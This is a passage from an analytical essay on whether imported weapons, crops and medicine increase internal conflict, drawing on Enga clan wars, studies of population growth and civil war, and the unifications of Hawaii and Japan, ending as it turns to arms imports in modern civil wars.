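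Ceasefires have continued to fail in some places and hold in others. NBC PNG's *Two killed as tribal violence rekindles on Western Highlands-Enga border* (2026) reports that a married couple died around New Year in a breach of a police ceasefire on Enga's eastern border. In April, after a new ceasefire in Wapenamanda, people handed over 76 weapons, including two hand grenades, according to NBC PNG's *76 guns, two grenades surrendered in Enga amnesty exercise* (2026). The next month the National Court ordered two clans in Kandep, another district of Enga, to stop fighting and conclude a peace agreement by 9 June. According to EMTV's *National Court Orders Ceasefire in Kandep* (2026), the clans' leaders had to pass the order on to their members, so it will work only if armed young men still listen to those leaders.

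These events show that the courts' success was not permanent, but they are not enough to tell whether wars have become more common again, because news reports concentrate on the worst incidents. UCDP counts a conflict as active only if it kills at least 25 people in a year, so it would have missed most of the Enga wars of 2006–10, which killed an average of five people each.

### Lorenz and inborn restraint

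The Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz attributed the danger of new weapons to human biology. In *On Aggression* (1963), he argued that animals with deadly natural weapons, such as wolves, had evolved strong inhibitions against killing their own kind, while animals that could do each other little harm, including humans, had never needed them. Someone attacked by an unarmed person usually has time to run away or beg for mercy. Weapons let people kill in an instant, often from too far away to see or hear an appeal that might have stopped them, and Lorenz thought this change came too quickly for stronger inhibitions to evolve.

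The contrast with other animals has not held up well, because field biologists have since observed wolves, lions and chimpanzees killing members of their own species. The point about distance is still plausible, and it may help explain why a gunman in an ambush kills people he would have spared at close quarters.

The Enga figures allow a rough test of whether inborn inhibitions determine how many people die in a war. Deaths per war rose from 3.7 to 19 when guns arrived, then fell by about three quarters while men were still using them. Inborn inhibitions cannot have changed much in those twenty years, so if they determined the number of deaths, it should have stayed high. People's decisions about when to stop fighting must account for most of the fall, whether they made them out of exhaustion, under pressure from the courts, or both.

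The Enga's refusal to use guns before 1990 is stronger evidence for the power of rules than the low death toll before colonial rule, because they deliberately limited a weapon they knew about. The low death toll could be partly explained by arrows being less deadly than bullets. Dinnen and Forsyth date the arrival of modern firearms in the highlands to the mid-1980s, so the Enga may have refused guns for several years. How much restraint this took depends on how many guns they could have obtained, which is unclear. In 1819, two groups of Ngāpuhi also set their muskets aside in a battle between kin.

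The importance of rules fits Lorenz's view that people had to make up for their weak instincts with reason and morality. The Enga case suggests that institutions can make up for much of this weakness, but that some rules are easier to keep than others. A ban on guns lasts only while everyone observes it. Once a few young men broke it, every neighbouring clan had a reason to arm, and the elders could not restore the ban by observing it themselves. Compensation was easier to revive, because two clans can settle a death by handing over pigs even if both still have their rifles.

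## Food, medicine and population pressure

Enga clans can settle a death with pigs partly because they have so many, and they feed them on an imported crop, the sweet potato. A crop or a medicine is no use in an ambush, but it can still lead to war if it allows more people to live on the same land. The idea goes back to Thomas Malthus in 1798. It has four steps, and any of them can fail:

1. Fewer people die, or there is more food, so the population grows. It will not grow for long if couples respond by having fewer children.
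2. People compete harder for land, water or pasture. They need not if they can clear new land, get more from the old or earn a living some other way.
3. The value of what a group could seize rises by more than the cost of fighting for it.
4. The groups cannot agree on a division and keep to it.

At the third step, a better crop could also have the opposite effect and make war less attractive, because people who earn more have more to lose by leaving their fields to fight.

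### When crowding makes land worth a war

Acemoglu, Fergusson and Johnson (2020), in *Population and Conflict*, use a simple model to show how crowding can encourage war. It divides output into wages, which reward work, and land rent, which goes to whoever holds the land. A family that farms its own fields gets both. In slightly altered form, a group's reason to fight is

net gain from attacking = (expected share of all land won × total land rent) − (fraction of wages lost × the group's wages).

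Suppose groups A and B have equal populations and each hold half of a valley. A would win a war with probability 0.7, and the winner takes half of the loser's land. A would therefore gain a tenth of the valley on average (0.7 × 25 percent − 0.3 × 25 percent). War costs each group a fifth of its wages.

| Situation | People | Wage per person | Total land rent | A's expected gain | A's loss | Result |
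|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the transfer | 100 | 8 | 200 | 20 | 80 | Peace |
| Medicine doubles the population | 200 | 3 | 800 | 80 | 60 | A attacks |
| The same, and a new crop doubles the harvest | 200 | 6 | 1,600 | 160 | 120 | A attacks |
| Medicine, and half the people find work off the land at a wage of 8 | 200 | 8 | 200 | 20 | 160 | Peace |

In the second row each extra worker adds little to the harvest, so wages fall while land becomes more valuable. In the third row a bigger harvest doubles both what A would lose and the value of B's land, so it may not prevent war. Higher output discourages fighting only if it raises wages by more than it raises land rent, as work off the land does in the last row.

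Population growth makes war more attractive in the second row because the share of output that goes to wages falls from 80 percent to 43 percent, but it does not always have this effect. If the share had stayed at 80 percent, A's loss would have been four times its gain however many people lived in the valley. In the original model, a larger population always favours war because the formula compares one person's lost wages with a fixed fraction of all the land rent in the society. If a growing group has to share its land among all its members, the result depends on how much crowding lowers wages.

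B might try to prevent the war by paying A. Acemoglu and colleagues think a commitment problem can rule this out. If A has only a brief opportunity to attack, B cannot credibly promise to keep paying once the opportunity has passed.

### The medical advances of the 1940s

In the 1940s, new antibiotics, the insecticide DDT and international health campaigns began to cut deaths from infectious disease around the world. Most of these methods came from a few industrialised countries. In the poorest third of the countries that Acemoglu and colleagues studied, the total population rose from about 1.13 billion in 1940 to 2.55 billion in 1980.

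To test whether this growth caused civil wars, the study used a source of population growth that had nothing to do with a country's own politics, based on the diseases people were dying of in 1940. The new treatments could save many more lives in a country with a lot of malaria and tuberculosis than in a country with little of either, whatever its government did next. Simply comparing population with conflict would not have shown cause, because war kills people and drives them abroad, and good government might both raise the population and keep the peace.

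The measure, called predicted mortality, covers 13 diseases:

predicted mortality = the sum, over all 13 diseases, of the country's 1940 death rate from each disease that the world cannot yet treat.

Once a treatment for a disease exists, the measure counts deaths from that disease as zero everywhere, even where the treatment has not arrived. If malaria killed 300 people per 100,000 each year in one country and 50 in another, the introduction of DDT lowers predicted mortality by 300 in the first and 50 in the second. The study then uses only the part of each country's population growth that this fall predicts. Such a measure, which economists call an instrument, works only if the diseases of 1940 affected later wars solely through population.

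Predicted mortality fell by an average of 469 deaths a year per 100,000 people. This fall was associated with a population increase of about 45 percent by 1980, about half the actual increase. A population increase of 10 percent led to about 0.62 more years of civil war in the 1980s than in the 1940s. In the average country, where the population roughly doubled, this comes to 4.2 more years. Civil war here means fighting between a government and organised opponents that kills at least 1,000 people in battle, so the figures exclude clan wars in which the state takes no part. Two other datasets, one with a much lower death threshold, gave similar or larger effects. Population growth had no apparent effect on wars between countries.

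The figure of 4.2 years cannot describe what happened in a typical country. Countries in the sample spent an average of 0.7 years of the 1940s in civil war, and 1.2 years of the 1980s. If population growth added 4.2 years, other changes must have removed almost four, but there were only 0.7 to remove. The estimate comes from a straight line that runs far outside the likely range for a country with no growth. It is more useful to compare the two halves of the sample. In the half where predicted mortality fell most, time spent in civil war rose from 0.98 to 2.09 years per decade. In the other half it fell from 0.44 to 0.25, so the gap widened by 1.3 years.

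One of the study's examples is also wrong. It attributes 2.8 extra years of war in El Salvador to population growth from 1.6 to 4.6 million. The calculation seems to use the wrong logarithm base, and the correct figure from the study's estimate is about 6.5 years.

If crowding was the cause, the extra wars should have been about resources and occurred where people had few other ways to make a living. The table shows how many extra years of conflict per decade were associated with a 10 percent larger population. The rows on growth and export prices break down the overall effect by two groups of countries.

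| Type of conflict or country | Extra years of conflict | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts over natural resources | 0.92 | 0.25 |
| Other conflicts | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Densely populated countries | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Sparsely populated countries | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Countries with slow economic growth | 0.62 | 0.21 |
| Countries with fast economic growth | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Many years of falling export prices | 0.45 | 0.19 |
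| Few years of falling export prices | 0.16 | 0.17 |

The pattern fits the theory well, though some rows are weaker evidence than others. The difference between dense and sparse countries could be due to chance. Civil war also slows economic growth, so slow-growing countries would tend to have more war even if growth did nothing to prevent it. World export prices are a better test, because a civil war in one country seldom affects them.

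The effect took decades to appear. *Population and Civil War* (Acemoglu, Fergusson and Johnson, 2017), an earlier version of the study, found that it was weak in the 1960s and 1970s and peaked in the 1980s. Compared with that peak, it was about a third smaller in the 1990s and half as large in the 2000s. The later version links part of this decline to the end of the Cold War, since population growth had more effect in countries where the American and Soviet intelligence services had intervened more.

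Africa is a serious gap in the sample. Only five of the 65 countries are African, South Africa and four on the Mediterranean or Atlantic coast of the north, because most of the continent has no reliable records of causes of death in the 1940s. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a separate study by Markus Brückner of 37 sub-Saharan countries, which used droughts to isolate the effect of population. It found that a 5 percent increase in population raised the risk of civil conflict by about six percentage points. But a drought can cause conflict by ruining the harvest as well as by changing the size of the population.

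### A replication that accounts for birth rates

Überfuhr's dissertation, *Economic and Demographic Development* (2022), re-examines the result in a chapter written with David Kreitmeir. The two economists replicated the original estimate exactly, then rebuilt the mortality figures because records for some countries covered only towns. When they used only national figures, which they preferred, the estimate hardly changed, from 0.62 extra years to 0.59. But the range of values compatible with the data now ran from −0.09 to 1.28, which includes zero effect. With three other ways of combining town and national records, the effect on civil war remained clearly positive.

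Their more damaging objection concerns the demographic transition, in which death rates fall before birth rates do and the population grows fast in between. Überfuhr counts a country as having completed the transition if life expectancy was above 50, births had been falling steadily and there were fewer than 30 births a year per 1,000 people. By these criteria, 26 countries had completed it by 1940 and 25 had not.

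Predicted mortality was a poor guide to population growth within either group. Countries with more to gain from the new medicine did not grow noticeably faster if they had not completed the transition, and if anything grew more slowly if they had. Predicted mortality had worked as an instrument in the full sample largely because countries with high mortality in 1940 also tended to have high birth rates. Their populations had already been growing faster between 1900 and 1940, before most of the new treatments existed.

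The original result is therefore no longer evidence that population growth caused civil wars. It may reflect some other difference between countries with high and low birth rates. The result held up when Acemoglu and colleagues allowed for separate trends by income, institutions and latitude, but none of these directly measures birth rates.

But Überfuhr goes too far in concluding that population no longer has a causal effect once one accounts for the transition. When the analysis allows each group its own trend, the estimates range from −16 to +11 depending on the mortality data, compared with 0.62 in the original. With estimates this erratic, the method can no longer measure the effect, so it cannot show that the effect is zero.

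### Malaria control in Mexico

The Mexican part of the original study compares places within one country, so it does not rely on comparing countries at different stages of the transition. In 1940 malaria caused 24 percent of deaths in the state of Tabasco but no more than 1 percent in Chihuahua, largely because of climate and geography. Mexico then sprayed DDT across the country, and reported cases fell from 41,000 in 1955 to 4,000 in 1960.

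Acemoglu and colleagues scored about 2,400 municipalities from 0 to 1 by how well the local temperature suits the malaria parasite. Compared with municipalities that scored 0, those at the average of 0.43 gained about 12 percent more people between 1940 and 1960. They also had about 1.5 more violent protests per 100,000 inhabitants in the 1960s, when the national average was 2.3.

The 1.5 extra protests are about two thirds of the average, far too many to come simply from there being more people to protest. The study divides protests by the 1940 population, so a place that grew by 12 percent would show only 12 percent more protests if its people were no angrier. Closer newspaper coverage of malarial places is also unlikely to explain the result, because non-violent protests were about equally common in places with more and less malaria. Violent protests over natural resources were nearly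 three times as common in the more malarial half of the country. The effect was strongest where drought struck during the growing season.

These findings are more convincing than the comparison of countries, but they concern a milder form of conflict. The researchers searched two national newspapers for protest stories containing words such as "disorder" or "aggression". Violent protesters in 1960s Mexico often targeted the ruling party rather than a neighbouring group. Hot, malarial places also differ from cool ones in other ways, and the estimated effect on violent protests fell by about a fifth when the researchers allowed for geography, education, ethnic composition and past conflict.

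### The sweet potato among the Enga

The Enga case is useful because the new crop, the sweet potato, arrived without new people, unlike DDT and muskets. Wiessner, Tumu and Pupu's *A Historical Ethnography of the Enga Economy of Papua New Guinea* draws on the oral histories of some 110 tribes, which elders passed down in men's houses for at least nine to twelve generations. European explorers probably carried the sweet potato from South America to Indonesia. It then spread through local trade and reached the Enga during a famine some 350 to 450 years ago. The Enga did not meet Europeans until the 1930s.

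The sweet potato allowed people to settle more permanently, farm the same ground more intensively and move to higher land. It also gave them a surplus to store as live pigs. The population grew, and warfare and migration followed. Moving uphill gave people more land to farm, but this did not prevent the wars. The upheaval lasted about two centuries, until clans began giving pigs as compensation.

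Wiessner and colleagues argue that economic growth alone could not have created the institutions that eventually limited the fighting. Big Men could persuade but not command, so they had to offer their followers something. They used feasts and rituals to change what people valued and whom they would cooperate with. The Tee exchange gave clans a reason to keep the peace. By the time Europeans arrived, it linked some 40,000 people in 355 clans and moved tens of thousands of pigs. The surplus had given people more to compete over, but they could also use it to make peace.

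The main weakness of this evidence is that Wiessner's record of early wars goes back only to roughly when the crop arrived, so it cannot show how often clans fought before then. Descendants may also remember wars and migrations better than quiet years. The sequence of events is still persuasive, because the crop arrived without the guns, traders and officials that make causes hard to separate in other cases.

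### Potatoes in Europe, sweet potatoes in China and maize in Africa

Other crops from the Americas seem to have had different effects. Iyigun, Nunn and Qian (2017), in *The Long-Run Effects of Agricultural Productivity on Conflict*, mapped battles in Europe, the Near East and North Africa between 1400 and 1900. The arrival of the potato reduced conflict for about two centuries, mainly by reducing civil conflicts. The potato also fed a growing population, so this is the net effect of more food and more people. It is evidence against the view that a transfer that increases population must lead to internal war. It does not rule out crowding, because population growth may have taken those two centuries to use up the extra food.

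In China, the sweet potato made drought less likely to cause revolts. Jia (2014), in *Weather Shocks, Sweet Potatoes and Peasant Revolts in Historical China*, studied 267 prefectures over four centuries. Before the sweet potato arrived, an exceptional drought raised the probability of a peasant revolt by about 0.7 percentage points, which more than doubled the usual risk. Afterwards, it raised the probability by only about 0.2 points, because sweet potatoes survive drought better than other crops. This is good evidence that hunger drove revolts and that a hardy crop could prevent some of them. It does not show whether revolts became rarer overall, since population growth could have made them more likely in ordinary years.

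Cherniwchan and Moreno-Cruz (2019), in *Maize and Precolonial Africa*, found that maize raised both population density and the number of people exported as slaves. They found little evidence that it reduced conflict or made Africans richer. Maize arrived where traders were buying captives, so raiders could sell the additional people. The higher exports suggest that population growth can put people at risk even where land is plentiful, if someone is willing to pay for captives. They do not prove that there was more war, for the same reasons that British slave-trade figures are hard to interpret.

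### Why the effects differed

One possible reason the results differ is that medicine increases the population before food and jobs catch up, while a new crop increases the food supply before the population grows. If so, a new crop should bring calm at first and pressure later. This fits the finding that the potato reduced conflict in and around Europe for about two centuries, but not the history of the Enga, who had their upheaval first and their most elaborate peacemaking later.

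Institutions may explain the difference. Much of Europe had courts and governments that could enforce a claim to a field, however unfairly. The Enga had nobody who could do this across clans, and they had to build a substitute while their population was already growing. However, when Acemoglu and colleagues divided countries by the quality of their institutions, they found no reliable difference in how strongly population affected conflict. Their measures of national government, such as limits on a ruler's power, may reveal little about whether two villages can settle a boundary dispute.

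The speed of population growth probably matters too. After 1940 the population of the poorest countries more than doubled within forty years, only partly because of the new medicine. The Enga took perhaps 200 years to develop compensation. Slower growth would have given people more time to clear land, change their crops and work out new rules, though none of these studies compares fast and slow growth with all else equal.

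The evidence that jobs outside farming reduce conflict is clearer. In the worked example, they were the only change that restored peace, and in the comparison of countries, almost all the extra conflict occurred where economic growth was slow. Überfuhr's objection also applies to the country comparison, because it relies on the same instrument. The Mexican drought result avoids that weakness and supports the same conclusion, since a failed harvest leaves rural people with less to lose by fighting.

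The data do not support a "youth bulge", a large share of young adults in the population, as an explanation for the wars after 1940. Many writers blame one because young men do most of the fighting and often have no work. But the new medicine had little effect on the share of people aged 15 to 34, and controlling for that share left the effect of population about the same. In some of the simpler comparisons, countries with a larger share of young people had less conflict. The same number of young men may be more dangerous where rifles are easy to get, as in Enga after 1990.

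### Whether saving lives was a mistake

Even if Acemoglu and colleagues were right about every civil war, that would not mean the world should have withheld penicillin or DDT. Predicted mortality fell by an average of 469 deaths a year per 100,000 people. That is more than nine times the death rate in the Enga gun wars and close to the usual estimate for the Musket Wars, which may well be too high. To cancel the benefit of the medicine, the additional wars would have had to kill people at nearly the rate of the Musket Wars every year. The 469 figure is somewhat too high because it assumes that each disease disappeared completely, and civil war does harm besides killing people. But the benefit would still outweigh the harm after correcting for both.

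Withholding treatment would also be a strange way to prevent violence, since it accepts certain deaths from disease to avoid deaths in war that might never happen. It would not reliably keep the peace either, because epidemics can cause fighting. The Iroquois, for example, raided for captives to replace people they had lost to disease.

If better medicine does increase conflict, that is a reason to send other help along with it. Acemoglu and colleagues reach the same conclusion and urge governments to make sure that economic opportunities grow as fast as the number of people looking for work. The evidence from Mexico suggests looking first at farming districts where disease control has recently succeeded and the rains have just failed.

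## When imported weapons ended internal wars

Hawaii and Japan were both in the middle of internal wars when foreign guns arrived. The wars ended within about ten years in Hawaii and about seventy in Japan. In each country, one group gained enough of an advantage to defeat or absorb its rivals, and then enforced peace among them. This consolidation is the strongest evidence against a general law that imported weapons increase internal conflict.

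A lead in weapons does not bring consolidation by itself. Hongi Hika had one, but he seldom kept the land of the people he defeated. To see why keeping the gains matters, suppose a leader fights a series of rivals one at a time, each with a strength of 1. The leader's chance of winning each fight is the leader's strength divided by the combined strength of both sides. Guns raise the leader's strength from 1 to 2, and absorbing a beaten rival adds another 1.

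| Leader | Chance of beating 4 rivals in a row | Chance of beating 20 rivals in a row |
|---|---|---|
| No guns, absorbs nobody | 6% | about 1 in a million |
| Guns, absorbs nobody | 20% | 0.03% |
| No guns, absorbs each loser | 20% | 5% |
| Guns, absorbs each loser | 33% | 9% |

Guns help as much as absorption against four rivals, but absorption matters far more against twenty because every victory makes the next one easier. Real rivals can also form alliances or buy their own guns, which would lower all these chances.

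### Hawaii

Consolidation of the Hawaiian islands under fewer rulers was well under way before guns played any part in it. Several hereditary rulers were fighting over the islands when Captain Cook reached them in 1778. *Transforming Hawai‘i* (D’Arcy, 2018) describes how Kahekili, the ruler of Maui, conquered O‘ahu in 1783. About two years later he crushed a rebellion there, killing most of the leading chiefs and many people who had not joined it. By the end of 1786 he held five islands and was on good terms with his half-brother Ka‘eokulani, who ruled Kaua‘i. The largest island, Hawai‘i, remained divided between Kamehameha and two other rulers.

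From late 1787, more and more ships in the Pacific fur trade stopped at the Hawaiian Islands for food, and some captains paid in firearms. At first, no ruler gained a clear lead. In March 1790, one of Kamehameha's chiefs seized a small schooner, the *Fair American*, in revenge for a beating another captain had given him. Kamehameha took the ship, its cannon and its only surviving crewman, Isaac Davis. He also detained John Young, the boatswain of a second ship. Both men became his gunners and advisers.

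That year Kamehameha invaded Maui with about 8,000 men. After several days of fighting, the defenders retreated into the narrow ‘Īao Valley, whose steep sides kept the attackers from outflanking them. Davis and Young fired the cannon into the packed ranks, and bodies choked the stream. But Kamehameha had to go home when Keōua, one of his rivals on Hawai‘i, attacked his lands. Keōua's warriors captured the cannon while its crew was reloading, and the next day they rushed Kamehameha's musketeers and took some of their guns. In 1791 Kahekili and Ka‘eokulani recovered Maui without a fight, leaving Kamehameha with no new territory from the victory he had won with foreign weapons.

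Kamehameha benefited more from his rivals' troubles. Keōua accepted his invitation to a temple dedication and died there as a human sacrifice. Kahekili and Ka‘eokulani lost a sea battle against Kamehameha, then kept a large army on Maui for years in case he invaded. Feeding the army caused severe hardship there and strained two neighbouring islands. When Kahekili died in 1794, his son Kalanikūpule fought and killed Ka‘eokulani with the help of foreign sailors, whom he had hired for 400 pigs. Kalanikūpule then seized the sailors' ships, loaded all his guns on board and set out to attack Kamehameha. The surviving sailors threw him overboard and sailed away with the guns.

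Kamehameha attacked O‘ahu soon afterwards, in 1795, with about 10,000 men. Some accounts give him 5,000 muskets, but D’Arcy thinks 600 is closer to the truth. His army broke the defenders in the Nu‘uanu Valley and drove some of them over the cliff at its head. Visitors heard that 300 to 500 defenders had died. Strong winds wrecked his first expedition against Kaua‘i in 1796, and an epidemic stopped a second in 1804. Kaua‘i's ruler accepted Kamehameha's authority in 1810 without a battle.

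Kamehameha fought his last battle against rebels on Hawai‘i in the winter of 1796–97, and peace then lasted until his death in 1819. He gave his chiefs land in scattered pieces, so none had a compact base for a revolt, and he made the most important ones live at his court. His stewards collected tribute and warned him if anyone was gathering armed men. In 1811 he learned that chiefs on O‘ahu were storing guns and powder. No revolt followed, and he collected his subjects' firearms.

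Most scholars think European weapons decided these wars. D'Arcy disagrees, and has good evidence on muskets. Visiting captains in the 1790s never reported seeing more than 20 or 30 in one place. Some burst on the first shot. A warrior could cross a musket's useful range in less time than it took to reload, which helps explain how Keōua's men seized some.

The argument that cannon mattered little is weaker. They helped to break strong positions at ‘Īao and Nu‘uanu that Kamehameha could not easily have outflanked. D’Arcy points out that both battles ended long campaigns that had already worn the defenders down, but Kamehameha's forces still had to storm the valleys. Kamehameha also chose to attack O‘ahu just after Kalanikūpule had lost his guns, so he presumably thought the guns mattered. Cannon probably made his conquests quicker and more certain, but they do not explain why he was able to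 keep the islands he conquered, when Kahekili's realm had broken up within months of its ruler's death.

### Japan

Japanese lords had been fighting one another for about a century when Portuguese traders sheltered from a storm at the island of Tanegashima in 1543. According to Japan's ministry of land, infrastructure, transport and tourism (MLIT), the island's lord bought two of their matchlock muskets and ordered a swordsmith to copy them. Some historians think that pirates had already brought similar guns from Southeast Asia. By about 1545, smiths in several towns on the main island were making matchlocks. Japanese lords could therefore get guns without waiting for a foreign ship, as Kamehameha had to, but they could not keep guns from their enemies for long by controlling a harbour.

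For decades, guns were used in Japan's internal wars without ending them. Armies grew, and by the 1590s gunners made up about 30 percent of Japanese forces. Oda Nobunaga began to unify the country, and Toyotomi Hideyoshi completed the task in 1590. Hideyoshi then sent his armies abroad, invading Korea in 1592 in a war that devastated the peninsula. After his death, Tokugawa Ieyasu seized power. He won the battle of Sekigahara in 1600, founded a military government, the shogunate, in 1603, and destroyed the Toyotomi family at Osaka in 1615.

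All the main lords had guns, so access to guns cannot explain who won. Guns may still have favoured large domains over small ones, because a lord needed money to equip and feed hundreds of gunners. The Date family of Sendai sent 100 gunners to Korea in 1592 and put 1,200 into the field in 1600. The popular story that Nobunaga won at Nagashino in 1575 with rotating volleys of gunfire is probably exaggerated, because some of his officers had taken command only days earlier.

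Politics did at least as much as imported weapons to end the wars. Hideyoshi settled boundary disputes between lords and set up hearings for quarrels between villages, so people could pursue claims without fighting. The Tokugawa made the lords spend long periods in the capital, Edo, and keep their wives and heirs there as hostages. The travel and the second household took money that lords might have spent on armies. After a major rebellion in 1637–38, Japan had no serious civil war for more than two centuries.

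### Did Japan give up the gun?

*Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto 2018) draws on the work of Japanese historians to show that the Japanese did not keep this peace by abandoning firearms. Many English-language writers believe they did. The idea comes mainly from Noel Perrin's 1979 book *Giving Up the Gun*, and people on both sides of the American gun debate have used it.

In 1588 Hideyoshi ordered villagers to surrender their weapons, including firearms, in a "sword hunt". In practice, officials cared more about who carried swords in public, because swords distinguished warriors from everyone else. Villagers kept guns for hunting and protecting crops from animals. In much of the Kumamoto domain, villagers had 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns and the lord's warriors had 200. After the rebellion of 1637–38, one lord confiscated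 324 guns from surviving rebels, and his successor gave them back in 1639.

Perrin was right that the government limited who could make guns and that production fell. Gunsmiths in the city of Sakai made almost 3,900 guns in 1653, but only about 500 a year by the end of the century. Much of this decline was due to the lack of wars. MLIT's *Guns as Status Symbols* describes how officials displayed fine muskets at home as a sign of rank, and Lauro's *Displaying authority* (2012) describes guns as part of the ceremonies the shogunate used to show its power.

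The important change was in how people could use guns. In 1610 the shogunate announced that if villagers used guns, bows or spears in a dispute over land or water, it would kill everyone in their village. According to Enomoto, lords and villagers also had an informal understanding that neither would shoot at the other, and rebels who brought guns to a protest usually fired them only as signals. Villages also decided who could be trusted with a gun, and one refused to renew a man's permission because he was selfish.

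Japan therefore shows that a society can keep many guns and still have little internal war, as long as people can settle disputes in other ways and expect severe punishment for fighting. It isn't evidence that confiscating guns brings peace. Its strict modern gun law goes back to the American-led occupation after 1945, which sought to disarm a defeated enemy.

### Conditions that favour consolidation

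The table compares the two countries with the Māori and the Enga, who acquired guns without a single winner emerging.

| | Hawaii | Japan | Māori | Enga |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of guns | Visiting ships, at a few ports | Local smiths | Visiting ships, at several harbours | Businessmen, politicians, police and soldiers |
| Rivals | Five rulers in 1790 | Many lords, grouped in alliances | Many independent tribes | About 110 tribes |
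| Leaders' power over followers | Rulers collected tribute and labour | Lords taxed villages and kept paid warriors | Chiefs led by standing and kinship | Big Men could persuade but not command |
| Outcome | One kingdom | One government over the lords | Rough equality in muskets | Repeated wars between clans |

Control of the supply route helped Kamehameha, though he never had a monopoly. He lived on O‘ahu from 1804 to 1810, probably in large part to influence the trade at Honolulu, but other chiefs kept buying guns there. In Japan, Ieyasu began to restrict the gunsmiths in 1607, several years after his main victory, so controlling the supply did more to preserve his peace than to create it. Among the Māori, Ngāpuhi lost their early lead because too many visiting traders were willing to sell guns to other tribes.

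Expensive weapons favour whoever has the most revenue. Few Hawaiian rulers could provide the powder, skilled gunners, and ship or carriage that a cannon needs, whereas a Māori community could buy a musket with pigs and potatoes. But the expense can also ruin a conqueror, as when Kahekili's army on Maui used up the resources of the islands it was defending. If both sides have similar revenue, expensive weapons are likely to exhaust them both.

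Territory that is easy to defend tends to prolong a war. The channel between O‘ahu and Kaua‘i kept Kaua‘i independent for fifteen years after the Battle of Nu‘uanu, and Māori trenches took away much of the attacker's advantage. Cannon can make such territory easier to take, as they did in the Hawaiian valleys, so how hard a country is to conquer may depend on which weapons are imported.

The number of rivals matters less if leaders who surrender can bring their followers with them. Japan had far more lords than Hawaii had rulers, but a defeated lord could become a vassal and go on taxing the same villages for the winner. An Enga clan that beat its neighbours could not take over a similar arrangement, because no leader could promise that the losers would obey. This is probably the most important difference between the four cases. Hawaii and Japan also lacked a common authority that could settle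 rivalries, but each had smaller authorities that a conqueror could combine into a larger one.

Four cases are too few to rank these conditions with confidence. This section includes Hawaii and Japan because their internal wars ended in peace. A fair test would also include would-be conquerors who had many of the same advantages and failed.

### The cost of peace by conquest

A conquest that ends a long series of wars may eventually save more lives than it takes. Suppose it kills 5 percent of the population and stops all internal fighting. If the earlier wars killed 0.5 percent of people a year, the usual estimate for the Musket Wars, ten years of peace would save as many lives as the conquest took. At 0.05 percent a year, the rate in the Enga gun wars, it would take a century. The Tokugawa peace lasted long enough in either case. Peace under Kamehameha lasted about 22 years, and his heirs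 had to put down a revolt in the year he died.

The calculation leaves out a good deal of harm. Kamehameha's army stayed on O‘ahu for more than a year after its victory and ate so much that the island suffered a famine. Later, with no rivals left to fight, chiefs sent commoners into the mountains to cut sandalwood, which the chiefs sold for foreign luxuries. In Japan, the rebels of 1637–38 and their families numbered about 37,000, and government forces are said to have killed most of them. A threat to wipe out a village does harm even if nobody carries it out, because people who live under it cannot safely resist an unjust ruler.

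One reply is that life under rival rulers was no freer. Hawaiian commoners owed labour to their chiefs long before 1795, and Kahekili had killed civilians on O‘ahu without cannon. This is a reason to count unification as an improvement for many of the people who survived it, but a poor reason for an outsider to arm one side in the hope of peace. In the example at the start, a leader who has guns, faces four rivals and absorbs everyone he beats still fails two times out of three, and his wars kill people whether or not he succeeds.

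## Arms imports and drones in modern civil wars

Since 1945 foreign powers have often armed one side of an internal conflict, usually the government. New tanks and aircraft may help a government deter its opponents or defeat them quickly. They may also provoke a war through the commitment problem, because opponents who expect the government to become much stronger have a reason to fight before it does.

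Individual cases show no consistent link between arms imports and civil war. *The build-up of coercive capacities* (Pamp, Rudolph and colleagues, 2018) contrasts Angola, which imported many weapons before wars broke out there in 1975 and 1998, with Liberia, which imported few or none before its wars of 1989 and 2000. Libya from 1974 to 1983 and the United Arab Emirates from 2004 to 2013 both bought large quantities of weapons, but neither had a civil war in those years.

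### Why a simple comparison misleads

Governments buy arms partly because they expect to need them, so arms importers can have more civil wars even if the arms don't cause them. Suppose that arms imports have no effect on the risk of civil war, which is 10 percent a year in each of 50 tense countries and 1 percent in each of 50 calm ones. If 40 of the tense countries and 10 of the calm ones import arms, the average risk is 8.2 percent among importers, about three times the 2.8 percent among the rest.

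Even if arms had halved the risk of war in every country that bought them, the importers' average would still be 4.1 percent, and the comparison would make arms appear to cause wars.

An early study, *The Arms Trade and the Incidence of Political Violence in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Craft and Smaldone, 2002), found that countries in the region that received more arms between 1967 and 1997 were more likely to be at war. Its models classified 90 percent of all cases correctly but only two thirds of the war cases, which are harder to predict. *Governments’ and rebel groups’ armaments and their impact on civil conflict* (Mehltretter, 2025) notes that the study's measure of war also included wars between states. The measure recorded whether a country was at war, not whether a war had just begun, so the link may partly reflect governments importing weapons because they were already fighting.

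Craft and Smaldone called arms acquisitions virtually necessary for war but did not claim to have shown that these acquisitions cause it. They may be right, since rebels and governments need some weapons to fight, but that would not show that more weapons make a war more likely.

### Frigates as a clue to the effect of tanks

To get around the problem, Pamp and colleagues looked for arms purchases that had nothing to do with an expected rebellion. They separated major weapons that are useful in a civil war (aircraft, armoured vehicles, artillery and missiles) from those that mostly are not (ships, anti-submarine weapons, air-defence systems and satellites). Sri Lanka's civil war, however, did include fighting at sea.

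A government that fears a neighbour's navy may buy frigates, and it often buys tanks as well to keep its forces balanced. A government that fears only rebels has little reason to buy frigates. Frigates can therefore serve as an instrument, much as the diseases of 1940 did in the research on population growth. In simplified form, the method has two steps:

1. imports useful in civil war = *a* × (imports of little use in civil war) + other factors
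2. risk of a new civil war = *b* × (imports predicted in step 1) + other factors

If *b* is above zero, weapons bought for other reasons still make civil war more likely.

One objection is that buying weapons could provoke a rebellion even if nobody uses them, because a ruler who spends heavily on frigates, for example, has less left for wages, courts and schools. Pamp and colleagues checked whether the second group of weapons had a separate link with civil war and found none. This weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out, because the check depends on other assumptions about what drives arms imports.

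Their other method, a simultaneous equations model, jointly estimates one equation for how conflict affects arms imports and another for how arms imports affect conflict. To separate the two effects, each equation needs at least one factor that the other leaves out. Pamp and colleagues put military spending and arms exports only in the equation for imports, and mountainous terrain and the share of people excluded from political power only in the equation for conflict. Military spending is a doubtful choice, since a government that expects a rebellion will probably raise its military budget. The results held when the model allowed the most questionable factors to affect both imports and conflict.

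The two methods gave similar estimates of *b*. The simultaneous equations also confirmed that the outbreak of conflict increases arms imports in the same year, but when Pamp and colleagues tested whether this had distorted the simpler estimates, they found no clear sign of it in several of their models.

### How much major weapons raise the risk

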